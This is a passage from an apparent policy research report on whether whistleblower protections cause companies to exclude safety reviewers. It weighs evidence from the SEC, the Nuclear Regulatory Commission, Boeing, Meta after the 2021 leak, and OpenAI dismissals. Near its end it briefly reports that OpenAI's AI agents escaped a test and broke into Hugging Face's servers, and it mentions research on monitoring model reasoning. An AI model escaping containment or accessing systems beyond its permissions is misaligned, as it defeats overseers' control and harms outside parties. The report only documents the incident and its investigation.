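The SEC therefore gave specialist staff less reason to report outside the company than it gave other employees. California did the reverse with SB 53. Both choices make sense, because specialists are the most likely to see a danger and also depend most on their colleagues' candor. But if Achiam is right about exclusion, the SEC's approach should do less damage, because a manager gains less by keeping information from a compliance officer than from anyone else who might report it.

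The 120-day wait also defines when an internal process has failed, which the 2024 letter did not do. The compliance officer does not have to judge whether the company's reply was good enough, and her colleagues know how long they have to fix the problem. For a safety reviewer, though, 120 days would often be longer than the whole launch.

The SEC's reports on the program are somewhat reassuring about internal reporting, since most of the company insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. But they are a poor sample of all employees, because the rules reward internal reporting and the SEC pays only for tips that lead to large penalties. Their behavior cannot show whether other employees stopped using hotlines or whether managers became more careful around compliance staff.

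A later court decision makes the effect of the 2011 rules even harder to isolate. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Employees who report only inside the company have to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which offers weaker remedies. Employees therefore have a reason to report to the SEC apart from the awards.

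Share prices suggest that investors expected the whistleblower rules to benefit the average US company, despite the damage that companies predicted. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2014), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, examined share prices around events connected with the rules and found significantly more positive returns for US companies overall. If investors had expected awards to ruin internal compliance, shares should have fallen when the rules became more likely. A later version of the paper appeared in an accounting journal in 2017.

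Other parts of Dodd-Frank were in the news during the same period and may also have affected share prices. Investors may have welcomed less fraud while also expecting weaker internal reporting, in which case a rise in prices would hide the harm that companies described. The average price change also doesn't show whether companies with well-run hotlines, which had the most to lose, gained or lost. And share prices reflect the forecasts of investors outside the company, who could not see how much managers told their auditors before or after the rules, or measure how much fraud the rules would prevent.

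### How well the cases match AI companies

| Adviser and rule | Required or permitted | Who hears | Can people avoid the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists, Tarasoff | Required | Potential victim, police or others who can help | Usually |
| Companies' lawyers, 2003 rule | Required inside the company, permitted to the SEC | Executives, board, SEC | Partly |
| Compliance staff, 2011 rules | Permitted, with limited rewards | SEC | Partly |
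| AI safety staff, SB 53 | Permitted | Managers, attorney general, federal authorities | Partly |

A duty to disclose removes the adviser's discretion. A therapist may have to act even if she is sure that her patient can be talked out of violence, so the patient can't rely on her sympathy. If the law only permits her to act, he can rely on her judgement and her record. The AI laws have this advantage because they leave a reviewer free to keep quiet, so a product lead can get to know the reviewer and rely on their judgement in the same way.

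But discretion can also make people more nervous. Tarasoff covers serious threats of violence, so a patient with no such thoughts has little reason to hold back. A product lead cannot predict as easily what a reviewer with a broad permission will consider dangerous enough to report. Achiam's complaint about "carte blanche" was about this unpredictability. A narrow permission, such as SB 53's for catastrophic risks, probably combines the advantages of discretion and a narrow scope, but it leaves many real dangers uncovered.

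Safety staff are unlikely to avoid risky models the way therapists avoided dangerous patients. Those therapists feared being sued for failing to act, but SB 53 does not punish an individual evaluator who decides not to report. If lawmakers imposed a personal duty to report, some evaluators might prefer not to examine the riskiest models, or might avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to report.

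A product team also cannot leave a compulsory review the way a patient can leave therapy, so it is more like a patient who keeps coming but says less. Most of the therapists in the 1987 survey suspected that patients did this.

Poddar risked confinement if his psychologist spoke, while a product lead usually risks a delay, some embarrassment or a smaller bonus. The product lead also has less right to secrecy than a patient, because the information belongs to the company and concerns risks to other people. Both differences should make him less guarded than a patient, unless he has broken the law himself.

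None of these rules protects an adviser who reveals a confidence to a newspaper. The mild effects in these cases are therefore evidence against Achiam's prediction only for laws like SB 53. Product teams could still shut out colleagues who may talk to a journalist, even if they tolerate those who may report to a regulator.

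## Surveys and case counts of employees who raised concerns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, asked its own employees who had formally objected to a decision at work whether colleagues had shut them out afterwards, and several said they had. The agency's rules forbade retaliation against these employees, so a formal promise of protection apparently does not prevent exclusion. However, very few people answered, and their answers cannot show whether the promise itself made colleagues more wary.

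### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

An NRC employee who helps write or review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence", a written objection that managers normally have to answer before they sign the document. A manager with a "compelling reason" may sign before the objection has been fully evaluated (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*). An employee who disagrees with a settled position can file a "differing professional opinion", which usually goes to a panel of three.

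An AI evaluator who disputes a launch report is in a similar position. She works inside the process, and the people she disagrees with can sometimes go ahead without answering her. But the NRC's procedures are more open than an AI company's. The NRC (2014) says it publishes summaries of its decisions on differing opinions and releases the main records if the employee who filed the opinion asks. Colleagues therefore know that an internal argument may become public.

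The agency's union contract and directives forbid retaliation against anyone who uses these procedures. But enforcement was weak, according to an internal study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The directives gave nobody the authority to investigate alleged retaliation, and the agency's anti-harassment policy did not cover harassment over a safety dispute.

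The NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs both procedures, sent anonymous questionnaires to employees whose cases had closed by the end of 2013. They could tick any of eleven possible consequences. One was that managers had excluded them from "work activities, discussions, and decisions", and another was that co-workers had done so. That is very close to the exclusion Achiam described. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives these results for people who had filed a non-concurrence:

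| Reported consequence | Share | Number, if eight people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance appraisal | 75% | 6 |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% | 5 |
| Missed promotion | 25% | 2 |
| Verbal abuse | 25% | 2 |

Only 32% said that managers had fully considered their views before making the decision.

These shares are high, but Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the procedure, points out that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are the most likely to reply. The percentages suggest another problem, because the four in the table match six, five, two and two people out of eight, but the 32% cannot come from a group of eight. A single group would need at least 56 people to produce all five figures.

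Few employees file non-concurrences, so the most likely explanation is that fewer people answered the question about consequences than the question about their views. The 2013 questionnaire had no separate question about whether respondents had suffered any consequence, so those who had suffered none may have ticked nothing. In that case, 63% is the rate of exclusion among people who suffered some retaliation, and the rate among all dissenters is lower. For example, if 19 people replied and eight ticked at least one consequence, the five who felt excluded would be 26% of all respondents.

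Even five people would matter at an agency that forbids retaliation, because each believed they had lost the access a reviewer needs. But an employee who has just lost an argument may see a routine change in her duties as punishment.

In a 2010 audit, the agency's inspector general checked some of the complaints about appraisals against records. He found several cases in which an employee's rating fell immediately after a non-concurrence, but he could not establish that the objection had caused the fall. Some ratings fall every year for other reasons, so a comparison with colleagues who had not objected would have helped. Still, the audit gives the complaints some support.

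### Nine people who all felt heard

The results for differing professional opinions initially look much better. In 2014, the NRC reported surveying the 12 employees who had filed one and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said management had heard their views. Seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award.

In the agency's later study, however, some people who had filed differing opinions told the Office of Enforcement that they had been reassigned, excluded from work activities or marked down in their appraisals. The NRC blacked out the percentages before it released the study, but Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, obtained an unredacted page. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Lochbaum noted that the 2013 figures included 11% and 22%, which are one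 and two people out of nine.

They are probably the same nine people. If so, an employee can feel that managers listened to her objection and still be excluded from other work. A company that asks its safety staff only whether they felt heard would miss that exclusion.

The survey also left out people who had already left the agency. Employees had filed 28 differing opinions since 2004, but only 12 of the people who filed them still worked there. Retirements and repeat filings probably explain part of the gap, but some people may have left because of how colleagues treated them. In a separate survey of people leaving the NRC between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% of respondents gave fear of retaliation as one of their reasons.

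The Office of Enforcement repeated its questionnaires for cases that closed between 2014 and 2016. The share of non-concurrence users who reported worse appraisals was smaller than in the earlier round, though some users still felt excluded. The response rate had also fallen, so it is unclear whether people's experiences had improved or fewer of the unhappiest had replied.

On Lochbaum's page for 2016, every percentage for people who had filed differing opinions was either 0% or 100%. Utility Dive reported that all the responses described exclusion and missed promotions, but Lochbaum acknowledged that "all" may mean one person. The NRC told Utility Dive that it had removed the numbers because it had promised confidentiality to a small group.

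### What the rest of the staff believed

Agency-wide surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are far more reliable, but they mostly measure what employees expect to happen if they raise concerns. In 1994, only a quarter of staff thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favorable, and some called filing one "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009.

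During that period the agency revised its rules on differing opinions and introduced the non-concurrence process. The rise in confidence is consistent with protections making employees more willing to speak up, but much else changed at the agency in those years, and employees who feel safe raising concerns may not raise them. Employees filed only two or three differing opinions a year, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions. That count is also inconclusive. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that it could rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones.

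About 15% of staff in 2015 said they would not be willing to use the formal procedures, and 82% of those, or about 12% of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. A fifth of staff had heard, within the past year, of someone whose supervisor reacted badly to a dissenting view. Hundreds of people can hear about a single case, so this figure does not measure the share of dissenters who suffered. For the same reason, one case could discourage dissent well beyond the team where it happened.

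The number of official complaints is much lower. When the Office of Enforcement asked other parts of the agency and the staff union for their records, it found about five reports of retaliation in three years. It could not tell whether some were duplicates. Employees who lose invitations may never complain, especially if they doubt anyone would investigate.

Until then, the agency-wide surveys had not asked employees whether they themselves had suffered retaliation for raising a concern. The NRC said in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* that it had proposed questions on retaliation for the next survey and was considering a neutral way to investigate complaints. It also stressed that the internal study did not represent a consensus.

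That next survey took place in February 2020, and 2,132 of 2,802 employees replied. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), senior and middle managers rated the procedures for differing views at least ten points more favorably than the agency as a whole, while employees who supervised nobody rated them significantly less favorably. Executives at an AI company could be just as mistaken about how safe their internal channels feel to an evaluator, so their assurances are weak evidence that a channel works.

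Harrison's review also suggests that fear is only one reason people avoid such a channel. It collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly complained about how long the procedures took. Employees who thought the procedures were ineffective were more reluctant to use them, and stronger protection would do little for employees who expect managers to ignore them.

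*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a possible government-run AI project have a dissent channel required to resolve concerns as well as receive them. A representative would speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. That might have helped at the NRC, where Harrison considered confidentiality impractical for non-concurrences.

### Boeing engineers who approve designs for the government

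Some safety reviewers have a legal role that their colleagues cannot simply ignore. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing still pays them, but they are supposed to judge the work independently. About 1,400 employees had this role in 2021.

In 2019, the year regulators grounded the 737 Max after its second crash, Boeing surveyed these employees. According to The Spokesman-Review, 44% reported undue pressure from management and 37% were concerned about retaliation if they spoke up. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* puts the response rate at 60%, compared with 30% to 40% for a typical survey of this kind. That makes the result more credible than the NRC's surveys of dissenters, though Boeing did not release the full results. The 37% figure measures fear of retaliation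 rather than how often it happened, and neither figure separates engineers who had refused an approval from those who had not.

The FAA ran its own, much smaller survey in 2021. It interviewed 32 of the employees, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. That is about 11 people, too few for a precise estimate. One of them said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it."

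In an Associated Press story that RallyPoint reposted, another employee described having to meet with a manager to explain a refusal to approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for someone else in the unit to approve it. The law required an approval, but it evidently left managers some choice over who gave it. A compulsory safety review at an AI company would have the same weakness if a product lead could choose the reviewer. An evaluator who often refused approval would get fewer assignments, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never skipped a review.

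The manager in that story wanted an approval, and nothing suggests that he feared a leak. A letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021) concerns disclosure more directly. In it, an FAA manager wrote that Boeing's culture appeared to hamper these employees from "communicating openly with the FAA". He also thought that Boeing strongly influenced who joined the unit and what work they were allowed to do. A legal right to talk to the regulator is less useful to employees if their employer controls the jobs that give them the information.

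Among these surveys, Boeing's come closest to a before-and-after test of stronger protection. After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the delegated employees, and Boeing reorganised their unit. In the company's next survey, 49% said that interference by management had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. If stronger legal protection had led managers to exclude many of these engineers, more of them would probably have reported worsening.

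This is only weak evidence against Achiam. The question was about interference, so engineers might have reported less of it if managers had quietly stopped consulting them early in projects. The crashes had also brought Boeing under intense public scrutiny, which could have improved managers' behavior without any change in the law.

An expert panel whose 2024 report the FAA published found that, even after the changes, delegated employees still doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The panel drew on seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* quotes its conclusion that this doubt affected how well the employees did their approval work. According to hearing remarks from the Office of Senator Cantwell (2024), the reorganisation reduced opportunities for retaliation, but interference continued.

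SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, said that two delegated engineers received career-damaging performance reviews after they stood firm under heavy pressure. The union was in a legal dispute with Boeing over the case, so this is one side's account, but it resembles what the NRC's dissenters reported.

### Thirty known whistleblowers

Company surveys miss people who have been fired or have left. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) includes such people by drawing 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The lists come from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and Beri and Baker gathered details from interviews and news reports.

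Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and the evidence was unclear for three more. The rate is therefore 57% to 67%, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of 17% to 30%.

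Thirteen of the 30 whistleblowers worried about retaliation and five did not. The evidence was unclear for the other 12, so the share who worried could be anywhere from 43% to 83%. All 30 reported the wrongdoing anyway, so this range covers only people who reported despite their fear and does not measure how many stayed silent because of it. Doubt that anyone would act was about as common, at 40% to 83%, which fits Harrison's finding that NRC employees worried about whether dissent would achieve anything.

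Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Cases in which internal reporting worked rarely become public, so these figures don't show that it usually fails. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns with their managers. The managers fix the problem for 950 of them and punish nobody. The other 50 get no answer and go public, and their employers punish 30 of them. A list of known whistleblowers would show a retaliation rate of 60%, although only 3% of the employees who raised concerns were punished.

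The true proportions could also be much worse than in this example, since employees whom managers punish for a private complaint may never become known either. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got a report out. The sample is a useful guide to what can happen to somebody as well known as Kokotajlo, but readers can learn little from it about an evaluator who persuades a product lead to delay a launch by a week.

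The cases also span four decades of changing law, in industries with different rules, so an overall retaliation rate cannot show whether people with stronger protection fared better.

### Separating protection from speaking up

Colleagues might exclude an employee for objecting to a decision or for having legal protection. To separate these two causes, researchers would need to know how often exclusion happens in each of four groups of employees. The figures below are invented.

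| Share left out of important meetings | Has never objected | Has objected |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 10% | 40% |
| With protection | 20% | 30% |

In this example, objecting harms employees whether or not the law protects them. Protection reduces the harm, since exclusion among those who have objected falls from 40% to 30%. But it also doubles exclusion among those who have never objected, the effect Achiam predicted. Both he and the signatories of the 2024 letter would be partly right.

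The NRC's surveys of dissenters cover only protected employees who objected. If 30% of them felt excluded, a researcher could not tell whether protection had helped them, harmed them or made no difference. Boeing's surveys combine protected employees who objected with those who did not, while Beri and Baker's cases combine protected and unprotected employees who spoke up. None of these sources measures exclusion separately among protected employees who have never objected.

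The NRC's questions would still be useful to an AI company that asked them of all its employees. A company in California could compare the answers of evaluators and engineers, whom SB 53 treats differently, and use a separate question to ask whether they have ever raised a formal concern.

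## How Facebook changed its safety work after the 2021 document leak

In October 2021 Facebook restricted who could read its internal discussions of platform safety, weeks after the Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that a former employee had taken. The company, which renamed itself Meta that month, also had lawyers screen its research on harm to users. This is good evidence that fear of disclosure can lead a technology company to limit safety work. But Facebook was reacting to a leak, not to a new law that made employees freer to talk, so this is only indirect evidence about the effects of whistleblower protection.

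Facebook mostly kept safety staff's findings from other employees and controlled what safety staff could study, whereas Achiam had expected product teams to keep their plans from safety staff.

### What Haugen took and whom she told

Frances Haugen worked in Facebook's Integrity division, which tries to make its platforms safer, until she resigned in April 2021. She took thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and the SEC, Congress received redacted copies, and other news outlets obtained them later, according to The Verge's *Eight things we learned from the Facebook Papers*. She sought protection under the SEC's whistleblower program. Lawyers quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker & Green said this would help shield her from legal claims over what she told regulators. They were less sure that the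 law protected a former employee who talked to Congress, and warned that going public brings greater legal risk. Fear of bad publicity may have protected her better than the law did. Facebook considered suing her but decided that people would think it was trying to silence a whistleblower, according to *Facebook's pushback*, a Journal report syndicated by Fox Business.

### The first weeks

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Journal's article on Instagram and teenage girls, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that recent events had made him consider changing how the company researched social issues. He complained that Apple avoided criticism by hardly studying such problems. Two other executives wanted to continue the research, though one suggested limiting it to problems clearly linked to the company's products. New Mexico's attorney general later obtained the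 exchange for a lawsuit, and The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes it.

Guy Rosen, who led integrity work, then set out several options. The mildest, which the executives recommended, was to centralize the teams that studied sensitive topics so that the company could better control access to their work. The most extreme was to disband the teams and hire outsiders when necessary. Zuckerberg had marked his email "privileged and confidential", so he was probably not writing for the public, which makes the email better evidence of his motives than a press statement. The exchange is also evidence that even a very damaging leak did not persuade the executives to give up the research.

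In October, Facebook told employees it would restrict who could view discussions of topics such as platform safety and election integrity. The company said in a memo, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, that leaks reduced the "effectiveness, efficiency, and morale" of the teams involved.

Heath (2021) reports in *Meta goes into lockdown* that Facebook implemented the restrictions using a list of the Integrity division's employees (just over 6,000 people) and staff in related departments. Anyone on the list could automatically join the division's private groups, while other employees had to request access. Several employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in the division when she gathered the documents.

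Facebook also put 10 of the 70 talks approved for an internal research conference through a second, stricter review. It withdrew two talks days before the event, including one on how researchers could cope with constant bad press. Senior leaders asked researchers to submit integrity reports for another review before sharing them, even in private groups. Some researchers learned that more managers would have to approve their projects before work began.

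One senior engineer warned that the rest of the company already understood integrity work poorly and that isolating discussions about it would make this worse. A product manager who never sees a safety finding cannot act on it and may not know which safety colleague to ask.

### What researchers told Congress in 2025

In 2025, six current and former Meta researchers made a disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026) is the official record of the hearing.

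Savage and Sattizahn had both joined Meta before the leak, so they could compare the company before and after it. But in early 2022 they moved to its virtual reality division, where Savage studied children and Sattizahn studied harm to users. Some of the extra scrutiny they described may have been due to these subjects rather than the leak.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes legal controls over every stage of research at Meta. The company assigned lawyers to researchers working on sensitive topics and required those researchers to submit their plans, data and reports for approval. Lawyers and managers limited researchers' questions and methods, softened or removed findings, and restricted who could read the reports. Sattizahn said that lawyers also had outside contractors collect data so that Meta could have it erased if it proved too sensitive.

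In one survey, Sattizahn found that 44% of virtual reality users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Women were about twice as likely as men to say the harm had caused them anxiety or stress. A lawyer then told him to drop the questions about emotional and psychological harm from future surveys. Sattizahn recalls in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that when he objected, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

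Deciding not to study a question can do more damage than restricting access to a report, because nobody at the company learns the answer. The biased warning system in Lin Nan's model has a similar effect.

Savage had a similar problem when Meta planned to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. She was the only researcher on her team who specialized in young users. Savage (2025) reports in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that Meta's lawyers took months to identify a way for her to study children under 13 and then never let her do the research. Instead, she read public reviews of virtual reality apps, looking for accounts of harm to children.

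Sattizahn also said that Meta isolated sensitive findings, so he could no longer share safety data with colleagues on other products. He added that internal restrictions prevented the company's law enforcement team from telling product teams what it had learned about the use of Meta's glasses in the 2025 New Year's attack in New Orleans. He had left the company by the time of the attack, so he must have heard this from someone else.

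According to Senator Grassley, Meta fired Sattizahn about six months after he complained that it was breaking children's privacy law, so he had a reason to resent the company. But he and Savage testified under oath, and the six researchers gave Congress thousands of pages of documents. A letter to Meta from U.S. senators quotes an instruction barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. That supports the claim that Meta restricted questions, whatever its reasons.

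### Meta's reply

Meta denied that its lawyers approved or rejected studies or edited results. It said lawyers gave advice, research leaders chose the studies, and the changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to make research accurate and useful. In a statement reported by TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, the company said it had approved nearly 180 studies since the start of 2022 on social issues related to its virtual reality division, including young people's safety and well-being.

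That is about four studies a month, which suggests Meta was still looking for harm. The researchers had complained that Meta restricted their work, not that it had stopped studying harm. Sattizahn replied that the six of them had conducted many of the studies themselves under those restrictions.

Savage pointed out that an approved study may never take place. Meta's chief technology officer approved her project on establishing users' real ages, with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company later cancelled it. Meta said research leaders dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replied that the parental tools were already public when the project was approved. There is also no comparable total from before the leak, so Meta's total can't show whether the amount of research rose or fell.

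One of the most serious accusations was that Meta had researchers delete the recording and notes of an interview in Germany. In the interview, a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy law. Savage and Sattizahn replied that the boy's mother had consented and that they had collected nothing that identified him. However, European privacy law can cover information about an identifiable child even if a relative provides it. Privacy is a much better reason for deleting such material than for no longer asking users whether they felt distressed.

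### What the courts have decided

In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., supported part of the researchers' account. The District's attorney general had sued Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over some documents about its research. Privilege does not cover advice a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud.

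Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to apply that exception. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

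Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial. Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that another judge, in federal court in California, found that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked for a reversal, D.C.'s appeals court refused in July 2026 to overturn Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error. That ruling does not establish that her order was correct.

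In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million. Those findings do not settle whether lawyers improperly altered research.

### Which reviewers gained influence

Some of Facebook's changes gave reviewers more say before a launch. In October 2021, the company slowed new product releases and paused some work on existing products while more than a dozen people reviewed both for risks to its reputation, according to Fox Business' *Facebook slows new products for ‘reputational reviews’*.

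Reviews of this kind can protect users if the most embarrassing flaws are also the most dangerous. Executives also discussed ending development of a version of Instagram for children. Zuckerberg refused, but the company said it had paused the project indefinitely. The pause changed the company's launch plans after a public disclosure.

The extra caution either did not last or did not reach every product. Sattizahn said that when Meta opened its main virtual reality app to children and to phone and computer users, leaders told him they had decided to launch without safety research to "boost user engagement". Reputational reviewers are also poor substitutes for safety staff because they have little reason to investigate harms that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

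### Other explanations for the restrictions

Facebook also faced lawsuits, which are the strongest alternative to the leak as an explanation for the legal screening. Sattizahn testified that lawyers told him dozens of times that some data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm. That would be a reason to avoid collecting the data even if no employee would leak it.

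The effect of each change can help distinguish Facebook's fear of leaks from its fear of court-ordered disclosure. Closing a discussion group makes leaks harder, but a court can still order the company to produce the messages.

| Change | Effect on safety work | Helps against leaks? | Helps against court orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed discussion groups | Fewer colleagues see findings | Yes | No |
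| Extra reviews before sharing | Findings reach colleagues later or not at all | Yes | Little, if the records survive |
| Lawyers remove questions and findings | Staff learn and record less | Yes | Yes |
| Reputational reviews | Reviewers can delay products | No | No |

The closed groups therefore look mainly like a response to leaks, while the legal screening could be a response to either leaks or legal trouble. The two threats are hard to separate because the leak led to some of the legal trouble. By December 2021, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating Instagram's effects on children, and Congress had held four hearings on matters raised in the Journal's articles.

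Facebook's growth may explain some of the closed groups. Its workforce had grown from 17,000 to more than 68,000 in five years. The company told reporters that it had been working on the change for months, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* (2021). Andrew Bosworth, the recently appointed chief technology officer, told staff that they were less likely to come across useful information by chance in such a large company. He also acknowledged that employees had lost some of the "good faith" that once bound them. Heath thought the scandals had clearly sped up the change.

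Meta's cost cuts came too late to explain the restrictions of 2021. In September 2022, when its share price and profits were falling, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its products (Fortune, 2022). Saving money is a plausible reason for that decision, so attributing it to the leak would require further evidence.

A change of leadership explains little, because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and started the review of research himself. Politics better explains a later case in which staff were excluded. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger reported in January 2025 that Zuckerberg had loosened the company's speech rules after a secretive six-week project that surprised even his policy and integrity teams. He may have feared leaks then too, but he could also have expected those teams to object.

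Comparing Meta with other companies would help show whether the leak led to its lawyers' control over research. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony and with people from Google, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had not heard of lawyers having such control anywhere else. Rival platforms faced many of the same privacy laws and political complaints, so his testimony suggests a cause particular to Meta, such as the leak. But if Zuckerberg was right that his rivals did much less research on harm, their lawyers also had less research to control.

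### Fear of leaks without a new protection

The SEC's whistleblower program was already a decade old when Haugen used it. Executives became more afraid of disclosure because thousands of their documents had just reached the press. A new legal protection might also make executives more afraid, but probably by much less, so Facebook's response is closer to a worst case than to what a law like SB 53 would cause.

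The restrictions also came from senior executives and lawyers rather than individual product managers, and they applied to whole groups of employees. Sattizahn and Savage described product teams that resisted safety features for fear of losing users, but did not describe colleagues who avoided the two of them because they might disclose information.

Zuckerberg's email and the closed groups followed newspaper articles, but the lawyers who warned Sattizahn about an outside audit were worried about investigators. Even if the law protects employees only when they talk to the authorities, a company that fears regulators as much as reporters could respond to them in the same way.

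Two of the six researchers who went to Congress still worked at Meta and stayed anonymous. Their lawyers wrote to Grassley (2026) that Meta fired both men in 2026 in retaliation, although it told one of them that a reorganization had eliminated his job. The lawyers argued that Meta could have identified the men from job details in their published statements and from its records of who had opened which files. This is one side's account, but if it is correct, neither anonymity nor their right to talk to Congress protected the two men, and the researchers still at Meta have good reason to keep quiet.

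## Safety staff and launch decisions at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside experts investigating a serious accident at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, while the employees said they had been doing their jobs.

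The dispute is good evidence for Achiam's 2024 argument that an AI company can make safety staff's access depend on whether it trusts them with secrets. He also predicted that safety staff would lose that trust if they had a right to disclose. The firings don't show whether he was right about this, because no whistleblower law clearly covered the conversations in question. Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI raise similar questions about what a company will tolerate from safety staff.

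### Aschenbrenner's memo and the alleged leak

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially over a leak. He blames his dismissal on the security memo he sent to the board, but OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to it.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing the sensitive details. OpenAI also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would probably become a government project. According to Mowshowitz, several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal at the company.

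The leak allegation came from a team that went through all of Aschenbrenner's communications. Mowshowitz argues that if this search found nothing worse, and if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on Aschenbrenner's own description of the document.

A company can also have another motive for acting on a real breach. Suppose 40 researchers send drafts to outside experts, and the company searches the messages of only one, who has annoyed the board. If it finds a message that broke a rule, it can truthfully give that as its reason for firing him. To judge whether the reason was a pretext, an investigator would need to know what the company did about the other 39.

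### Beiermeister's opposition to a launch

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues she worried about its safeguards for children. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said the allegation was false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

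If her opposition to the launch contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI punished her for arguing inside the company. That would matter a great deal for safety work, but it would not support Achiam's claim about disclosure, since the reported dispute did not involve a leak. If OpenAI dismissed her for the reason it gave, her dismissal is not evidence of how the company treats critics. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is correct, because anyone who reviews products for a living is likely to have opposed one recently.

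SB 53 probably does not cover a policy executive worried about sexual content. She might have had a claim under California's general whistleblower law if she had warned that the product would break the law.

### What Korbak, Wang and Balesni did

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August.

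Korbak handled technical communication with METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping that reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

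The investigation and Balesni's project both depended on frank conversations with outsiders. METR could hardly investigate an accident if its contact at OpenAI was afraid to answer questions, and rival companies would not agree to limits that nobody would explain to them. Achiam was concerned that employees who disclose too much would lose their employer's trust, but an employee in Korbak's position could also lose the evaluator's trust by disclosing too little.

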